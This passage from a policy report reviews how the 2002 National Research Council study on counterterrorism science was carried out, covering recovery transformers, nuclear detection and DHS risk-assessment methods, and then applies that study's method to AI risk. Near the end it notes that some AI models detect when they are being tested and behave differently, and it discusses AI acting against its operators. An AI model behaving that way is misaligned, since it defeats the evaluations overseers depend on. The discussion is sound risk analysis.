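The committee's advice on transformers was much narrower. Extra-high-voltage transformers connect the main lines of the power grid, and most are so large and specialised that a replacement can take months or years to arrive. The committee asked the Department of Energy and the industry to find out whether engineers could develop a modular, universal substitute. The units would be fairly small and easy to move, and a utility could use several in place of a large transformer until a permanent replacement was ready.

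The Department of Homeland Security later supported a project very close to this description. Stiegemeier (2016), in *Prototype Recovery Transformer and Ballistic Protection Solutions Offer Practical Solutions*, gives a detailed account of the trial, though he led the design team at ABB, the manufacturer, and so had an interest in presenting it well. On Monday 12 March 2012, crews in St Louis loaded three stored transformers onto road trailers. They drove them more than 900 miles to a substation in Houston, reassembled them and had them running by Saturday evening. The operation took five days, 10 hours and 10 minutes, compared with a usual time of two months or more according to DHS S&T's *Recovery Transformer (RecX)*, the department's own summary. The transformers passed a year of monitoring and were still working in late 2015.

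The modular prototype converted between 345 and 138 kilovolts, which Stiegemeier describes as the most widely used combination in the country, so it could not replace every large transformer. The trial was also a planned drill, with the equipment already built and in storage. A department official told AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, that the goal was to prove that crews could transport and install a transformer faster. They did, but a utility benefits only if somebody has already bought a spare.

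Neither Stiegemeier nor the department's summary credits *Making the Nation Safer*. Stiegemeier traces the concept to an industry project that began before September 2001. If he is right about the date, the NRC committee may have been recommending something engineers were already considering. The advice was still good, and a prominent report may have helped sustain interest in the idea, but there is no sign that the report started the project.

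A later National Research Council report, *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012), says that companies would almost certainly not develop and stockpile many such transformers without substantial federal money. The Council had sent the report to the Department of Homeland Security for a security review in 2007, and the public waited five years for an unclassified version. In 2015 Congress asked the Department of Energy to plan a national reserve of large transformers. In 2017 the department recommended instead that the government encourage the industry's own arrangements for sharing spares.

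### One agency for nuclear research

The committee found little evidence that anyone was coordinating research on countering nuclear and radiological terrorism, weighing it against other needs, or getting the results to the people who would use them. It asked the government to name one agency to lead this research, with a focused and adequately funded programme.

In April 2005 President Bush created the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office within the Department of Homeland Security, and Congress established it in law the next year. The office brought together work on detecting nuclear material smuggled into the country. The committee had asked for something broader, but other departments kept their own nuclear research. The office's resemblance to the committee's proposal is weak evidence that the advice led to its creation, because it came almost three years after the report and anyone who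 saw several agencies doing similar work might have thought of putting one in charge.

Its best-known project was a drive-through cargo detector called the advanced spectroscopic portal. Existing port detectors could register radiation but not identify its source, so harmless goods such as ceramics and cat litter set them off. The new machines were meant to distinguish such goods from bomb material. In 2006 the department announced contracts worth up to about $1.2 billion. Government auditors questioned the tests and whether the machines were enough of an improvement to justify their price. The department cancelled the programme in 2011 after spending well over $200 million. In December 2017 the department merged the office into a new one responsible for countering all weapons of mass destruction.

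The NRC committee warned in 2002 that sensors are difficult to evaluate because their performance depends on the setting and the operator, and it wanted independent testing to guide what the government bought. The detector programme supports that advice more strongly than it supports having a single lead agency, since a lead agency can still buy the wrong equipment.

### Who pays for protection?

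Much of the committee's advice depended on private companies, which had little reason to follow it. A power company pays for a spare transformer itself, but its customers bear most of the loss from a blackout. The committee recognised this problem and said the solution might be regulation, financial incentives or voluntary agreements, depending on the industry. It left government and business to choose through dialogue.

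Branscomb set out the options more fully in 2004. The government could compel companies to act. It could help pay for research, though companies would still have to buy the equipment. It could exempt them from competition law so that they could agree on common standards, as the chemical industry had done successfully with plant safety. Or it could support insurance against terrorism, with lower premiums for firms that protected themselves.

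The committee preferred measures that also bring everyday benefits. A system that tracks shipping containers for security can also help a company find lost cargo. A grid that isolates a damaged section after an attack can do the same after an ordinary failure. Branscomb argued that such measures would make companies more willing to invest and the public more willing to accept the cost and inconvenience. He also thought they would improve the quality of security research by connecting it with the rest of science.

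This answer works when the company itself receives enough of the benefit, but it works less well for transformers. A mobile spare transformer is useful after a storm as well as after an attack, but customers gain the most because they get their electricity back sooner. That is a reason for public money or regulation even when a measure has everyday uses.

An attack did more to change the rules for substations than the prospect of everyday benefits did. In 2013 gunmen in California shot at 17 transformers, causing damage that, by Stiegemeier's account, cost about $15.4 million to repair, though the utility rerouted power and avoided a major blackout. Federal regulators then ordered standards that required owners to assess their critical substations and prepare security plans by August 2016. In 2002 the committee had only asked the government to urge owners to put up physical barriers.

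## Comparing unlike risks since 2002, and applying the method to AI

The 2002 committee left the ranking of dangers across areas to the government, which began with biological attack. In April 2004 President Bush told the Department of Homeland Security to assess biological threats every two years, as a guide to which defences to fund first. A later directive called for a single assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

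### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

The department hired the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor, which completed the first assessment in 2006. The assessment ranked 28 agents by risk: 27 natural pathogens and an engineered strain of anthrax that resists several drugs.

Battelle used an event tree, which splits an attack into steps such as starting a plot, choosing a target, choosing a pathogen, producing it and releasing it. Dozens of experts on biological weapons estimated the probability of each step. Battelle multiplied the probabilities along each path and used models of how diseases spread to estimate the resulting harm. According to the National Academies' *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), the 2006 results counted only deaths, although the department had also assessed risk by illness and direct economic costs. Counting only deaths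 would make the anthrax letters of 2001 a minor event.

A National Research Council committee wrote that 2008 volume after the department asked it to review the assessment. The committee advised officials not to base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected the faults in it. In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, five of the members (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) explained that they objected mainly to how the experts had assigned probabilities to terrorists' choices. The experts had treated those choices like the chance of an earthquake or a reactor failure, even though terrorists, unlike earthquakes, may look for the least protected city.

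Parnell and colleagues illustrate this with 11 September. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts had put the chance of a major al-Qaeda attack in a given year at 1 in 10, the chance that it would target the World Trade Center at 1 in 100, and the chance that it would use an airliner at 1 in 50. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 50,000 chance of such an attack that year. With 3,000 deaths, the expected loss is 0.06 deaths a year, so an official would have seen little reason to act.

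The example is less damaging to event trees than it looks, because any single plot described in that much detail should have a small probability. If there were 5,000 combinations of target and weapon as likely and as deadly as this one, the whole tree would give 300 expected deaths a year, which is a good reason to act. The more serious problem is that after the government strengthens cockpit doors, the experts' probabilities for every other target stay the same, even though those targets have become more attractive to attackers.

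The committee also thought the disease models were too complicated for the available evidence. The models required figures that nobody had measured for any pathogen on the list, including anthrax, so their results looked more precise than they were.

It suggested three kinds of model that work out the attacker's best choice instead of asking experts to guess it. A decision model treats each side's actions as choices and leaves to chance only matters such as whether the attacker obtains the pathogen. In a three-stage model, the government invests in defences, the attacker responds to them, and the government then reacts with whatever it has bought. A game-theoretic model is similar but lets the consequences vary at random. All three need assumptions about what terrorists want and can do. Leitenberg criticised this advice.

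The Department of Homeland Security promised to adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations", which left it free to decide which ones those were.

The 2008 committee still compared dangers without a model. Parnell and colleagues open their article with a passage from its report in which the committee calls biological terrorism "arguably the most important homeland security challenge of our era" and judges that it could cause far more casualties than nuclear terrorism. They offer no calculation for this. After rejecting the government's ranking, the committee relied on its own judgement, much as the 2002 committee had.

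### Terrorism and natural hazards

Congress then asked for a wider review. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) examined six of the department's models and processes. The review found that the models for earthquakes, floods and hurricanes were near the state of the art, because they rested on extensive data and analysts had checked them against real events. It found no terrorism method yet good enough to support decisions, and advised "only low confidence" in most of the department's risk analyses. The department mostly used population as a substitute for risk in its grants to states and cities.

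The risks from natural hazards can also be hard to estimate. The National Research Council noted that for rare disasters in which one hazard sets off another, a small change in assumptions can change the estimated risk by orders of magnitude.

The department usually calculated risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, or roughly the chance that someone attempts an attack, the chance that the attempt succeeds, and the harm if it does. Multiplying them is valid only if the three are independent. The state of a town's levees doesn't affect whether the river rises, but a terrorist may well attack a building because it has weak doors. The reviewers accepted that risk depends on all three factors, R = f(T,V,C), but said the department should not simply multiply them for terrorism.

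The reviewers also distinguished two ways of comparing risks. An integrated analysis converts every risk to a common measure and combines them. A comparative analysis puts the risks side by side, each with its own units and uncertainties. The reviewers recommended the comparative kind and said it was not practical to combine terrorism and natural disasters into one meaningful number. This supports the 2002 committee's decision not to make a single list, since the reviewers had studied the government's own models and still thought such a list would probably mislead.

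They were more hopeful about comparing protective measures. A city can look for the cheapest way to bring its emergency hospitals up to a given standard without deciding how many hurricanes are as bad as one attack. The 2002 committee's preference for measures that help against several dangers rests on similar reasoning.

The department still wanted to know which risks were greatest. According to Domestic Preparedness, it asked RAND in 2016 to design a method for comparing natural and man-made threats so that it could set priorities among its missions.

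### Six global hazards

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risks over the next 30 years. They turned to the RAND-run centre that had taken over the Homeland Security Institute's analytical role, and it produced the *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024).

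It covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, sudden and severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The Act, as quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank, defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization" at the global scale. The attacks of 11 September would not have met this threshold, which is much higher than the 2002 committee's.

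RAND asked similar questions about each hazard: what causes the risk, how uncertain the estimates are, and whether the risk is likely to change in the next decade. It estimated likelihood and consequences only where this was feasible, and chose not to focus on probabilities. The result resembles the comparative analysis that the National Research Council had recommended. This approach suits hazards for which the evidence is so uneven. Geologists can date past eruptions and astronomers can track asteroids, but no AI catastrophe on this scale has happened, so there is no record for calculating a rate.

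Two features of RAND's assessment limit what an official can learn from it about AI. First, it covers the technology as it stood in 2024. AI has improved greatly since then, while the chance of a supervolcano has hardly changed, so the AI section needs replacing much sooner than the rest. Second, it lists AI as a separate risk, although AI could contribute to others. If someone used AI to help design a pathogen, the resulting pandemic would belong under both AI and pandemics.

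### Two studies of AI risk in 2026

The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded by scientists who built the first atomic bombs, examined those connections with funding from the Future of Life Institute. It held six roundtables between 2025 and 2026. Four covered AI in nuclear command, biology, cyber operations and the military, one covered highly autonomous AI, and the last covered all the areas together. More than 300 people took part in its workshops. Its *Converging Risks* (2026) brings the results together.

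The paper also uses threat, vulnerability and consequence, and warns that multiplying them is a rule of thumb. It argues that AI can raise all three at once by giving attackers new abilities, making systems harder to understand and leaving less time to respond. If risk were the product of the three, a 50 percent rise in each would more than triple it.

The Federation described three views of AI: that people exaggerate it, that it is a powerful but manageable technology, and that it may lead to autonomous systems beyond human control. It did not seek a consensus or produce a ranking, but recommended policies that would be useful under more than one of these views, such as better testing and more technical expertise in government. This approach is sensible when experts disagree so much, but it gives an official little help in choosing between, say, biological and cyber defences.

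The other study, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, did produce numbers. It surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk using the Delphi method, in which experts answer, see the group's answers and reasons without names attached, and may then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies would carry on as before, and once on the assumption that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The five risks with the highest average severity were:

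| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions (95% interval) | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
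| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

In all, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe without new precautions.

The order within the top five means very little, because the severity scores are almost equal and the intervals overlap. The categories also overlap. The definition of "dangerous capabilities" includes weapons development and cyber-offence, so the same attack could count under two headings, as a toxic release could in 2002. Competition is more a cause of other harms than a harm in itself.

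The scale also has the common-measure problem that the 2010 reviewers warned about. If a million deaths and $100 billion are equally bad, a life is worth $100,000, which few of the experts would probably have accepted. The researchers acknowledged that harms at the same level might not be equivalent.

The probabilities may be too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and research on forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. In an earlier tournament, forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent, though these were for a much larger disaster, with 800 million deaths. But even if the estimates are ten times too high, the danger would still justify considerable expense.

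The survey covered probabilities but not which precautions would work or what they would cost. The 2002 panels concentrated on what science could do about each threat and gave no probabilities. An official with a budget needs both kinds of information to decide what to spend it on.

### What carries over to AI

This report draws the parallel between these studies and *Making the Nation Safer* for analysis, and direct influence is not documented. One indirect link is a Federation footnote citing the 2010 review on the limits of the risk formula.

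The 2002 committee observed that a system can be a means of attack, a target or a means of response, and AI can be all three. A criminal can use a model to find flaws in software, a spy can steal or manipulate the model, and a defender can use it to find the same flaws first. Adding AI as a tenth area to the original nine would separate it from most of the places where it matters, so it would be better to keep panels for biology, computer security, nuclear weapons and so on, and ask each of them the same additional questions. What can an attacker do with AI that was too difficult before? Which defences does AI improve? What would happen if the defenders' AI failed?

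Each panel could then use the 2002 timeline. Most of the Federation's recommendations have an obvious place on it:

| Phase | Example for AI |
|---|---|
| Intelligence and surveillance | Tests that give early warning of dangerous capabilities |
| Prevention | Secure storage of models and limits on who can use the riskiest abilities |
| Protection | AI that helps defenders secure computer systems |
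| Interdiction | Monitoring of models in use, to catch attempted misuse |
| Response and recovery | Public health plans and crisis communication |
| Attribution | Audit logs and incident reports |

Within an area, a panel could rank attacks as the committee did, by how hard they are to launch and how feasible it is to limit the damage. It would have to assess each factor with and without AI. In computer security, for instance, AI could let a less skilled attacker exploit a flaw but also let a company repair it sooner, so the panel would need to judge which effect was larger.

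The committee's attention to interdependence may be the most useful part of its method. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, November 2026) describes a small example. AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and organisations hurried to install patches. On 17 November an internal network that the National Security Agency uses for classified information went offline. The agency said this happened during routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems, including the agency's, had not come back up after the PHP patching.

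If Clayton was right, no attacker was involved. A panel on computer security would have counted finding the flaws as a success, and a panel on intelligence agencies might not have known that the agencies' networks were exposed to a problem with PHP. Only someone looking at both subjects would have seen the risk in patching quickly.

The same report also shows that failures close together in time may be unrelated. Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Apple had outages within a week of each other, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the country for more than four hours. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. An assessor therefore needs to trace how one failure led to another, as Clayton claimed to do in one case.

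### What does not carry over

The 2002 panels could study their areas separately because a terrorist's progress with uranium revealed little about anyone's progress with computer viruses. AI weakens that assumption, since the same model may help with several kinds of attack. Suppose two panels each study a different attack, and each puts its yearly chance at 1 percent if AI improves slowly and 19 percent if it improves quickly. If the two speeds are equally likely, each panel will report 10 percent. Treating the reports as independent gives a 1 percent chance of both attacks in a year, but the correct figure is 1.8 percent, because rapid progress makes both more likely. With three such attacks, the chance of all of them is more than three times the figure calculated by assuming independence. The MIT researchers did not estimate any joint probability, but noted that catastrophes from their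 24 risks were likely to be correlated.

The panels should therefore agree on a few scenarios for AI progress before they start and report a separate estimate for each one. That would be a fairly easy change to the method.

The method is harder to apply to AI that acts against its operators' wishes. The 2002 committee judged likelihood partly by whether an attack needed many people, an insider or the resources of a state. These three tests, like the threat of retaliation, assume a human attacker. Red teams are also less reliable because some models can detect when they are being tested, as the Federation points out, and may then behave differently.

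People who regard AI as an ordinary technology would reply that humans will remain the main source of danger, in which case the old questions are still the right ones. But the experts in the MIT survey put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at about 17 percent by 2030, or 9 percent with practical precautions. Even if those figures are far too high, an assessment that left out the possibility would be hard to defend. An assessment should also cover accidents, which the 2002 study did not, since it was about deliberate attacks.

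The pace of change in AI is another difficulty, even for a study as quick as the 2002 one. The experts in the MIT survey judged AI as it was in autumn 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Global Risk Nexus Project* (2025) lists a first workshop memo, on nuclear command, from June 2025, 11 months before the final synthesis. After a delay that long, an account of what the best models can do might be out of date, though an account of how power grids fail probably would not be.

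The 2002 committee treated its report as a starting point and left later work to a permanent institute. A standing staff could repeat the questions about AI every few months without revisiting subjects that change more slowly.

The department repeated its bioterrorism assessment in 2008, but Parnell and colleagues wrote that none of the changes would have altered the reviewers' judgement of the method. Frequent updates do little good if nobody outside an organisation can make the organisation correct a basic mistake. The 2010 reviewers doubted that one department could gather and keep all the expertise needed to manage risk for the whole country, and they wanted the government's own specialists to closely control contractors' work.

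An institute for AI would also need different information. The 2002 committee lacked intelligence that the government already had. Much of the important evidence about AI belongs to the companies that develop it, and a security clearance would not be enough to obtain it. The Federation therefore wants agencies to have access to the tools, trusted channels to the developers, and enough skill to check the companies' claims themselves.
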